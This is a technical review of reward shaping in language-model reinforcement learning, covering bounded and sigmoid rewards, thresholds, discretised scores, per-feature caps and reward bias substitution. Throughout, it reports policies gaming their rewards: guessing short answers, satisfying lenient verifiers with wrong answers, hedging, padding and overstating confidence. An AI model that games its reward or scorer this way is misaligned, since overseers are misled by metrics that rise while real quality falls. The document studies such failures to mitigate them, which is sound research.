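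We can learn little about saturation from these differences in accuracy, which probably reflect chance. In the maths task, every answer earned either 0 or 1. PAR replaces these rewards with two other values in the same order, and GRPO's standardisation then gives almost exactly the same advantages as before.

In the dialogue task, training the smaller model raised its average raw score only from 0.051 to 0.084. The sigmoid is almost linear over such a small range. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, PAR would have done little except divide the differences between them by four, and standardisation cancels that division.

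Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted 10% of the rewards in the dialogue task, giving poor responses the highest reward in the group and good responses the lowest. The smaller model's average proxy reward fell from 0.0839 to 0.0808 with ordinary GRPO and from 0.0841 to 0.0814 with PAR. A bound offers little protection against such errors because the false rewards are no larger than the genuine ones.

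WARM, the best of the methods that changed the reward model, did less well in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which reports PPO experiments with WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking. The rate of biased responses rose with all three, and reached 100% fastest with WARM. WARM also led to the highest win rate, above 90%, compared with 64% and 70% for the others, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen the most biased policy. Averaging several reward models can cancel errors that differ between them, but not a bias they have all learned from the same data.

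### Steadier value estimates or less incentive to exploit flaws?

Bounding the score could help by making the critic's estimates steadier or by reducing what the policy gains from the reward model's flaws. Fu and colleagues suggest that the effect on the critic is an important part of the explanation.

The best evidence that something also went wrong with the training itself comes from four of the raw runs, two under PPO and two under A2C, in which the proxy reward eventually fell along with the win rate. A policy that was only getting better at exploiting the reward model would not lose proxy reward. None of the GRPO runs collapsed in this way, and PAR prevented all four collapses.

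The researchers also show that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. This is weaker evidence, because the loss is a squared error and depends on the size of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 8 would divide the loss by 64, even if the predictions were no more accurate relative to the rewards. The critic's error as a share of the variation in returns would be a more useful measure. The PPO implementation standardises advantages within each batch, so large rewards do not automatically cause large policy updates, although inaccurate predictions can still add noise to them.

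PAR helps less under GRPO, possibly because GRPO has no critic to stabilise, because standardising the rewards weakens the bound, or both. This result therefore does not settle the question.

A weaker incentive to exploit flaws must also explain part of the benefit. GRPO uses no critic, yet Llama3.1-8B trained with PAR under GRPO ended about 10 percentage points above the same model trained on the raw score. The LSC results support this explanation too, since policies at similar KL distances used fewer shortcuts when the reward levelled off. Centring alone reduces the variation in reward between prompts, which should make training steadier, but Wang and colleagues found that it did not improve the results. However, they used PPO, so a steadier critic may still have contributed to the gain from the full LSC reward.

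The two effects probably matter at different stages. A steadier critic best explains why PAR runs avoided the sudden collapses in which win rates fell as low as zero. The weaker incentive better explains why PAR reduced or delayed the slower declines, though it did not always prevent them.

### Policies can still exploit bounded rewards

Experiments with simple rewards show that a policy can exploit a bounded score even when training uses no critic. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on several pairs of rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one experiment, an answer earned a point for being correct and another for being short. When the researchers added the two points, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22% of maths problems within four attempts. When they gave the point for brevity only to correct answers, it solved 58%.

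The policy had learned to guess. A smaller model trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards replied with only "1" when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, although the answer is 4. A short guess always gets the point for brevity, while a long attempt at a hard problem gets the point for correctness only some of the time. If long attempts succeed 60% of the time, they average 0.6 points, while a guess gets at least 1.

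Capping the total at 1 would not solve this problem. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one prompt and three actions, in which the point for brevity is easier to earn than the point for correctness. They prove that, on average, GRPO's updates lead the policy to the action that reliably earns the easier point, wherever the policy starts. The proof covers any rule that treats the two points equally and gives more for one point than for none. A total capped at 1 meets both conditions and also removes the extra credit for an answer that is both correct and short.

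The same failure can occur with a single reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO training against a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. The verifier already accepted many of the starting model's wrong answers. After training on only 320 responses per run, the average acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, although no answer could earn more than the fixed reward for acceptance.

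## What is lost when a score saturates?

When a score saturates, the policy gets almost the same reward for an answer scoring 6 points above the reference response as for one scoring 4 points above it. If the higher-scoring answer is better, users miss out on some of that improvement. If the two are equally good and the reward model scores them differently by mistake, saturation keeps the policy from learning that mistake. Researchers disagree about which happens more often near the top of the scale.

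### The best bounded reward when the score is accurate

Wang, Lin and colleagues asked which reward between 0 and B would serve users best, assuming that the score correctly measures value to the user. They treated the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward and the language model then responds with the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

They prove that the best choice is a threshold for each prompt. Every response worth more than the threshold m earns B, and every response worth less earns 0. To see why, suppose the designer slightly raises the reward for one response, y. That response becomes more probable at the expense of all the others, and the average value U changes at the rate

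(1/β) · π(y) · (u(y) − U),

where u(y) is the value of the response and π(y) is its probability. The rate is positive for every response better than the average, so the designer should raise its reward all the way to B. It is negative for every response worse than the average, so the designer should lower its reward to 0. The threshold is therefore the average value under the policy that the threshold itself produces.

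The researchers illustrate the benefit with a political question. The reference model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards equal these values and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, it gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average value to the user rises to 1.69.

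This gain comes entirely from widening the reward gap from 1 point to 3, and dividing β by 3 would have the same effect. Either change moves the policy from 0.07 to 1.0 nats away from the reference model. The example shows that a larger reward gap relative to β can overcome a tendency of the reference model, but two responses are too few to compare a threshold with other shapes.

Suppose there are five answers with qualities 1 to 5, and the reference model gives them 40%, 30%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the time, respectively. The table shows the optimal policies when β is 1.

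| Reward | Highest minus lowest reward | KL in nats | Average quality | Answers of quality 4 | Answers of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 9% | 1% |
| Proportional to quality | 3 | 0.36 | 2.94 | 29% | 7% |
| Threshold at 3.38 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.38 | 62% | 7% |
| Proportional to quality | 5.15 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 42% | 17% |

If rewards can span only 3 points, the threshold gives the highest average quality because it uses the limited range fully. If they can span a wider range, a reward proportional to quality gives the highest average quality possible at a given KL distance. The threshold does worse at the same distance because it rewards an excellent answer no more than a good one. Here, its average quality is 0.2 points lower, and the best answer appears 7% of the time instead of 17%.

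Because a hard threshold reacts abruptly to small changes in score, the researchers use a softer version in practice:

B · σ(α · (r − m)),

where α controls the steepness. If α is 0, every response earns B/2 and the policy doesn't change. As α grows, the curve approaches the hard threshold. With B and α both at 1, this is PAR with a single reference response that scores m. The methods differ mainly in where they centre the curve. PAR centres it on ordinary answers, whose average quality in the example is 2.01, while the threshold sits at 3.38.

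To estimate m, the researchers sample ten responses from the reference model and score them. They search for the value of m at which the weighted sum of r − m is zero, giving responses that score at least m a weight of e^(B/β) and the others a weight of 1. As B/β grows, m approaches the highest of the ten scores.

### Does the threshold beat a plain cap?

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested these rewards with two methods that steer a model as it generates text, without retraining it. Controlled decoding trains a network to predict the final score of an unfinished response. ARGS uses the reward model to score the text so far with each candidate next token added. The table gives average rewards for Qwen3-8B on a set of Reddit prompts.

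| Reward used for steering | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Unshaped score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Plain cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid centred on the mean score | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Sigmoid centred on the threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

The plain cap removed almost all the benefit of controlled decoding, but under ARGS it did slightly better than the unshaped score. The researchers attribute the lost benefit to the cap treating the best answers the same as acceptable ones. Using the same cap for every prompt, whatever its usual scores, may also have contributed. The last two rows differ only in where the sigmoid is centred, and the higher centre did better.

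However, the same reward model both steered and scored the answers, which can make the scores misleading. In another experiment in the same study, which used ARGS at high reward strength (a low β), the unbounded reward gave the highest average score, but GPT-4 rated the answers as good as or better than the reference model's in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the reward for each token at 2 or 5 lowered the average score but raised GPT-4's ratings. The plain cap might therefore have produced better answers despite its lower scores in the table.

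GPT-4 also compared the threshold method's answers with those from three alternatives. On average, it rated them at least as good in 67% of comparisons with the unshaped score, 70% with min-max rescaling and 67% with mean-standard-deviation scaling. These figures include ties, so two equally good methods would each get 67% if a third of their comparisons were ties. The comparisons left out the plain cap and the sigmoid centred on the mean, so they do not show whether the threshold method produces better answers than either.

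The evidence for the threshold method was weaker when a different reward model scored the answers. In three such tests, the method scored 3.40 against 3.20 for the unshaped score, −0.66 against −0.97, and −4.52 against −4.58. The gain was smallest in the test where the two reward models disagreed most, on 40% of pairs of responses. The researchers left reinforcement learning for future work.

### Equally good answers with different scores

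The opposing argument is that many of the score differences a bound hides are errors. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of a reward model. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other, and a reward model with low specificity is oversensitive.

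Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has six correct answers across the singles and two of the doubles events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on these answers was 83% and its specificity only 25%.

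A sigmoid would not solve this problem. If the reference response scored −10, PAR would give Djokovic a reward of almost 1, Hsieh 0.86 and Farah's partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, less than 0.01. Saturation removes false differences only where the curve is flat, but these scores lie on both sides of its steepest part.

Most benchmarks cannot detect oversensitivity because they contain only pairs in which one response is better. Suppose quality comes in levels 1 point apart, and the reward model's error is evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5. Every better response then outscores every worse one, so the model gets a perfect result on these benchmarks. Yet the scores of two equally good responses differ by a third of a point on average. If the errors come from features that a policy can learn, such as a preferred tone, training will reinforce the features that raise the score.

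In this case, developers can remove all the false differences and keep all the real ones by cutting the scale halfway between levels and giving every score within a level the same reward. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, for two levels of quality and bell-shaped errors, discretising always raises the average of discriminative ability and specificity, though it erases some real differences. The proof assumes that developers know where to cut. In the Wimbledon example, no cut could separate all the right answers from the wrong ones, because Sock outscored Farah.

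### Sorting responses into clusters

In practice, nobody knows where the levels lie, so the researchers estimate how uncertain each score is and group responses that the reward model cannot reliably tell apart. Their method requires no further training of the reward model:

1. Score each response four more times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the four scores gives a standard deviation for the response.
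2. For each pair of responses, treat both scores as bell curves and calculate the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a minimum, p*, for every pair in a cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by their mean scores and use the ranks as rewards.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 points and p* to 0.8. Suppose three responses score 14, 9 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 3. The probability is 88% for each neighbouring pair but only 50% for the highest and lowest. The middle response can therefore share a cluster with either of the others, but the three cannot all share one. A response that scores 60 would form its own cluster and earn only one more point than the next-highest response.

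Exact ties help under GRPO, because standardising enlarges small gaps between scores but leaves equal scores equal. They don't help when one response in a group of eight lands in a higher cluster than the other seven, because that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group that size. The extra scoring made GRPO training about 15% slower.

The researchers tested four reward models on Ties, a subset of RewardBench 2 prompts with several correct answers. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the raw score, then the figure for the clusters. Strict accuracy is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

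| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

In all four models, specificity rose more than discriminative ability fell, but strict accuracy fell sharply. The drop in discriminative ability was large for GRM and ArmoRM. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm in training.

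### Do policies improve?

To see what policies learn from such scores, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs favoured the response that followed precise instructions. The rest, 10% of the pairs in one version and 20% in another, favoured whichever of two equally correct responses was more hedged, with words like "possibly" and "maybe".

With 20%, policies trained on the raw score improved at first, then hedged increasingly and followed instructions less well. Discretising the reward curbed the hedging and preserved most of the improvement in following instructions. Clipping the reward worked well with 10%, but the researchers write that it "proves disastrous" with 20%. They suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping can remove the reward for following instructions instead of the reward for hedging.

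In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using each of the four reward models. They tried two values of β, with three runs for each. They tested the resulting policies on instruction following (IFEval), school maths (GSM8K) and harder maths (MATH), where the starting model scored 77.5, 77.3 and 47.2. Discretised rewards did better than raw rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14.

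A gap of one standard deviation across three runs is weak evidence for any single comparison, but ten clear differences in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. The absence of clear losses is less reassuring, because one failed run in three widens the spread so much that a large drop in the average can still count as no clear difference. One run with Skywork V2 and discretised rewards did fail on MATH, because the policy answered the worked examples instead of the question.

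### Why small differences slow learning

Hiding differences between responses also slows training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, each reinforcement learning update has little effect.

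"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or true, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy reward at the start of training. Suppose a policy's scores vary only a little around their mean. Under PAR, V is about 200 times smaller if that mean is 4 points above the reference than if it equals the reference. All else being equal, the minimum time is then about six times as long.

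In one experiment, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the gold reward and made a copy that ranked every response identically but put their scores closer together. They compared this copy with five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. With all the rewards on the same scale, the copy's reward variance was 0.11, while the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

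Policies trained on the copy improved more slowly in gold reward than policies trained on less accurate models. For about the first two epochs, training on an ordinary reward model even raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

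The advantage of high variance was temporary. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the ordinary reward models. Best-of-n does not need variance, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Viswanathan and colleagues accept that training needs variance in reward, but argue that it helps only when it separates better responses from worse ones. When equally good responses get different scores, the policy learns to pursue scoring errors. Slow learning near the top of a saturated score is therefore a loss only if the policy still has real improvements to make there.

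### How much does accuracy at the top matter?

Optimisation concentrates on the highest scores, so mistakes there have the most influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, express each answer's true quality as its percentile among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1. They assume that the proxy reward rearranges these same values. The KL distance then depends only on β, and the average quality under the optimal policy is

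∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy reward u. With β at 0.1, answers in the top tenth of proxy rewards account for 63% of the policy's output, and those in the bottom tenth for less than 0.01%. The researchers calculate that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL distances, even if it misranks everything else.

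The formula also shows how much harm a cap can prevent. Suppose the proxy ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the top ones. As β approaches zero, the policy settles on the answer with the highest proxy reward, which is the worst of that top group. If a cap gave every answer in the group the same reward, the policy would choose among them in the same proportions as the reference model.

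| Answers in the top group | Average percentile if ranked correctly | With a cap | If ranked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Top 50% | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Capping the score for the top 10% of answers lowers the expected result by 5 percentile points if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly, raises it by 5 if it ranks them backwards, and makes no difference on average if it ranks them at random. Percentiles can understate the loss, since the best of a thousand attempts at a proof may be the only correct one. The theory also assumes that equally good answers always get the same proxy reward, so it doesn't cover oversensitivity.

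Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at the top of the score range using rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model uses to score a response. Rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66% to 70% of pairs written by a weak model, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs written by a stronger one. They counted ties as errors, so the figures below 50% do not mean that the rubrics were worse than chance.

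Developers can also improve a reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers instead of giving up on it. In the same study, refining each rubric with a pair of excellent answers instead of merely good ones raised the trained policy's win rate from 22.4% to 26.5% on medical prompts and from 39.1% to 42.2% on financial ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which may have biased the win rates, but scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.291 to 0.316.

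### Where should saturation begin?

A score should probably level off at the break-even point, where the reward model can no longer rank the policy's own answers better than chance. A lower bound mostly discards useful information, while a higher one leaves in score differences that mostly reward errors. Developers could look for this point by asking people to compare pairs of answers at several score levels, and repeating the comparisons as the policy changes.

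The existing evidence suggests that saturation should start somewhat above the score of an ordinary answer. In the PAR study, the reward model's predicted win probabilities tracked another model's judgements up to about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response. The log-sigmoid reward LSC uses a reference at the 85th percentile, and the threshold of Wang, Lin and colleagues is also above the average answer. All three methods set the level separately for each prompt. But lower fixed caps gave better win rates in the PAR study, so starting saturation too late may do more harm than starting it too early when the KL penalty is weak.

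Saturation should begin much later, if at all, when a program can measure success directly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does the opposite of saturation by giving extra weight to rare, high rewards. In tests that included maze navigation and code optimisation, it helped policies avoid getting stuck on mediocre solutions. Making a fast program even faster is still an improvement, so levelling off the reward would discard correct information.

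As a policy trained with a learned reward model succeeds, most of its answers will eventually fall on the flat part of the curve, where better answers earn little extra reward, and learning will slow. Raising the level at which the score saturates would restore the incentive to improve, but unless developers also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, the policy would be pursuing scores that nobody has checked.

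## How can the credit for a single feature be capped?

Even when the whole score is bounded, a large credit for one feature can offset an error. Suppose an error lowers the centred score by 3 points and each use of a phrase that the reward model scores highly raises it by 0.8. Ten uses add 8 points, so an answer with one error and ten uses has a centred score of 5. The table shows what happens if the phrase can add at most 1.6 points, the credit for two uses, before the sigmoid is applied to the total.

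| Answer | Centred score | Sigmoid of the total | Sigmoid after capping the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, no uses | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Flawed, ten uses | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.20 |
| Correct, one use | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct, ten uses | 8.0 | 0.9997 | 0.83 |

Without the cap, the flawed answer scores far higher than the correct answer that uses the phrase once. The cap lowers the flawed answer's score to 0.20 and leaves the correct answer's at 0.69. Measuring the phrase's share of the score is easy if developers write the reward as a formula, but harder if one network produces a single number.

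### Features that a program can count

The simplest limit is presence scoring, which gives credit for a feature's first use and none for later ones. In the example, the phrase would add 0.8 points however often it appeared, and the flawed answer would get 0.10. This suits features that help only the first time they appear, such as a safety warning. For bold type, a cap at several uses works better.

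Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward entirely from features a program can measure. They trained policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Their first version gave one point per 100 words. The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had got good results from a reward based on length, but they trained for at most 400 steps and set a target length.

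Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences in the response that were distinct. A 100-word response with no repeated sequences earns 1 point. If the policy pastes that text ten times, the length reward rises to 10, but only about a tenth of the sequences are distinct, so the product is still about 1. The formula therefore rewards each distinct sequence roughly once, which is presence scoring applied to every sequence in the text. The policy could still raise its score by adding new text unrelated to the prompt, so the gold reward eventually fell, though by much less.

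The next version also multiplied the reward by a measure of how closely the response matched the topic of the prompt. This prevented the steep fall in gold reward, and the rank correlation between proxy and gold rewards during training reached 0.86. The final version removed the credit for length on questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. It gave the steadiest rise in gold reward on both datasets.

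None of these versions caps length for open-ended prompts. They multiply the feature scores, so a long response with almost no relevance scores almost nothing. If the scores were added, length could make up for irrelevance, and Kim and Seo found that multiplying worked better. The gold reward model may itself give higher scores to longer answers, so the results do not show that people would want responses of that length.

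Rewarding a feature only once does not stop a policy from guessing. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) used GRPO to train a model to list the emotions shown in a video. Its accuracy measure groups synonyms together, so repeating an emotion in different words neither raises nor lowers the score. But every additional word might match one of the correct labels, and the model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words.

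The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the accuracy reward. If the model lists n words and the correct answer has m labels, the multiplier is 1 when n is no larger than m. For longer lists, it is one of the following:

- P₁ = 1 / (n − m + 1)
- P₂ = m / n
- P₃ = log m / log n

The table shows the multipliers when there are three correct labels.

| Words listed | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
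|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Going from three words to six therefore increases the reward only if the accuracy score more than quadruples under P₁, more than doubles under P₂ or rises by more than 63% under P₃. P₃ is usually the mildest, but when there is only one correct label, log m is zero, so any list of two or more words gets no reward.

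All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. On the main test, the model scored 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with P₁, P₂ and P₃. A comparable model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so the penalties preserved most of the improvement. The unpenalised model's small lead may not reflect better answers, because the test uses the same accuracy measure that the long lists inflate. Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃, because P₁ made the reward deteriorate during training. Over three runs, P₂ and P₃ averaged 68.05 and 68.00, a difference too small to show which is better.

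### Components with their own scores

Some rewards combine several component scores, each of which measures something useful. The difficulty is finding the level at which raising a component score stops helping. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level the proxy point and find it by experiment.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic text measures. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this estimate rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

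The two rewards were correlated, so raising one affected how much of the other was useful. The researchers therefore estimated quality for different combinations of the two scores and used the pair with the highest estimate. These joint proxy points gave better results than proxy points found for each reward separately.

Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each component's average score to equal its proxy point. Each component has a weight that rises while its average is too low and falls while it is too high. The weight can become negative, so that a higher component score lowers the reward, whereas a cap would only stop the reward from increasing. In a variant that required each average to be at least its proxy point, one score kept rising past that level, and the policy ended up slightly worse.

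Both versions did better than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. The main weakness is that finding a proxy point requires a measure of true quality. The researchers reduced the computation needed by searching for the targets within a single, longer run, but they tested only two components and one small model.

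*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes using the method with one learned reward model and the most conservative of several estimated proxy points. With only one reward model, the constraint limits the whole score, not individual features.

A constraint on an average is also looser than a cap on each response. If the average credit for the phrase in the opening example must be 1.6, a policy can meet the constraint by using the phrase ten times in a fifth of its answers and never in the rest.

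Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, instead reshape a component's score for every response. They borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, under which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the first units are worth a great deal. For a raw component score r and a threshold τ, the new score is

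- b · (r − τ) at or below the threshold
- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) above it, or log(r − τ + 1) if γ is 1.

Here b controls how heavily low scores count, and γ controls how quickly the curve flattens. With the settings that worked best (τ = 0, γ = 1 and b = 2), raw scores of −2, 1, 3 and 7 become −4, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Each further gain above the threshold adds less, but the curve is logarithmic at γ = 1 and has no upper limit. The formula has a ceiling, equal to 1/(γ − 1), only if γ is greater than 1.

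Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of an unmodified helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. A larger Gemma model then compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it rated the resulting policy more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. The flattening of high scores contributed little, since removing it lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. When the researchers instead removed the extra penalty on low scores, helpfulness dropped sharply because the policy often avoided answering. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalising very low scores than for limiting credit for high ones.

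### Splitting a learned score

Most reward models return one number, so developers have to separate a feature's credit from the rest before they can limit it. *ODIN* (2024), one of the methods in the PAR study, does this for length by giving the reward model separate length and quality outputs. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the annotators' choices. Additional loss terms increase the length output's correlation with response length, reduce the quality output's correlation with it, and push the two outputs' final weights to be perpendicular.

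Training the policy on the quality output alone in effect caps the credit for length at zero. Developers could in principle keep the length output and cap it above zero, which would preserve some credit for answers of ordinary length.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 comparisons. By one measure, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality output. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, GPT-4 rated policies trained on the quality output above policies trained on an ordinary reward model, including some with a length penalty or a clipped reward. Eight students who rated the responses also preferred the policies trained on the quality output.

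The remaining errors suggest that the separation was incomplete. On pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer, the quality output scored that answer higher only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Since annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality output still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across all responses and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

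ODIN's failure in the PAR study suggests that a separation learned from ordinary responses may not hold for the unusual ones a policy produces under a weak KL penalty.

Length is easy to name and measure, but developers may not know which features a policy is exploiting. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, look for such features after training:

1. They collect responses from the language model before and after RLHF and train a new reward model to recognise the later ones. The recovered reward explains how RLHF changed the model's behaviour.
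2. A sparse autoencoder divides this reward model's score into contributions from individual features.
3. They examine responses already known to exploit the original reward and flag features that add at least two standard deviations more than usual to the score.
4. The flagged features form the hacking part of the reward, and the others form the clean part.

The researchers then retrain the policy in three ways. The first uses only the clean part, the second subtracts the hacking part, and the third caps the hacking part's average, typically at 10% to 20% of its original value. The third method uses a penalty that grows while the average is above the cap and shrinks while it is below. The table compares these methods with ordinary PPO and two common remedies.

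| Method | Gold reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Clipping the whole reward | 3.72 | 53.8% | 19.5% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Ceiling on the hacking part | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Subtracting the hacking part | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% |

All three targeted methods did better than clipping the whole reward. The ceiling worked about as well as subtraction, and both did better than ignoring the hacking part. Ignoring it probably did worse because retraining starts from a policy that already exploits these features. Ignoring them removes the incentive to use them more but does little to reduce their use.

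The method depends on roughly 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking, so it may miss kinds that nobody has noticed. In the tests on length, it flagged 22 features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The ceiling again applies to the average, not to each response.

### Does limiting one feature encourage another?

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues argued that reducing a reward model's reliance on one spurious feature can lead the policy to exploit others that are correlated with it. They call this reward bias substitution. Their theory applies when developers calibrate a correction on one set of responses, called the audit set, and then train a policy that writes different responses.

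A typical correction estimates how many points the reward model gives for a feature on the audit set and subtracts them. On those responses, the corrected score no longer depends on the targeted feature, and its dependence on every other feature is unchanged. The correction is therefore guaranteed to pass a test for these properties on the audit set. But the trained policy's behaviour also depends on how the features correlate in the reference model's responses.

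For example, suppose the reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. Both features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's responses, and β is 1. The optimal policy raises each feature's average by that feature's credit plus the other feature's credit times the correlation between the two.

| Correlation | Credit for length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
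|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Kept | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0 | Kept | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | Removed | 0 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | Kept | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| +0.5 | Removed | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the credit for length doubles the rise in confidence if the reference model's confident answers tend to be short, but makes the rise smaller if they tend to be long. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases.

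Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by whether true quality rises or falls and whether other spurious features change. They prove that no test on the audit set, even one with access to the true reward, can always distinguish four outcomes: a clean success, a success that also shifts another spurious feature, a harmful substitution, and an overcorrection that lowers quality without shifting other spurious features. To prove this, they construct four reference models for which every audit result is identical but the trained policies fall into different categories. Measuring quality and the other features on responses from policies trained with and without the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

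The researchers looked for substitution in practice by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response and did four runs at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
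| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of flattery did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers interpret this as a shift from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Caveats add length, so with λ at 8, leaving out a ten-token caveat raises the score by 0.8 points.

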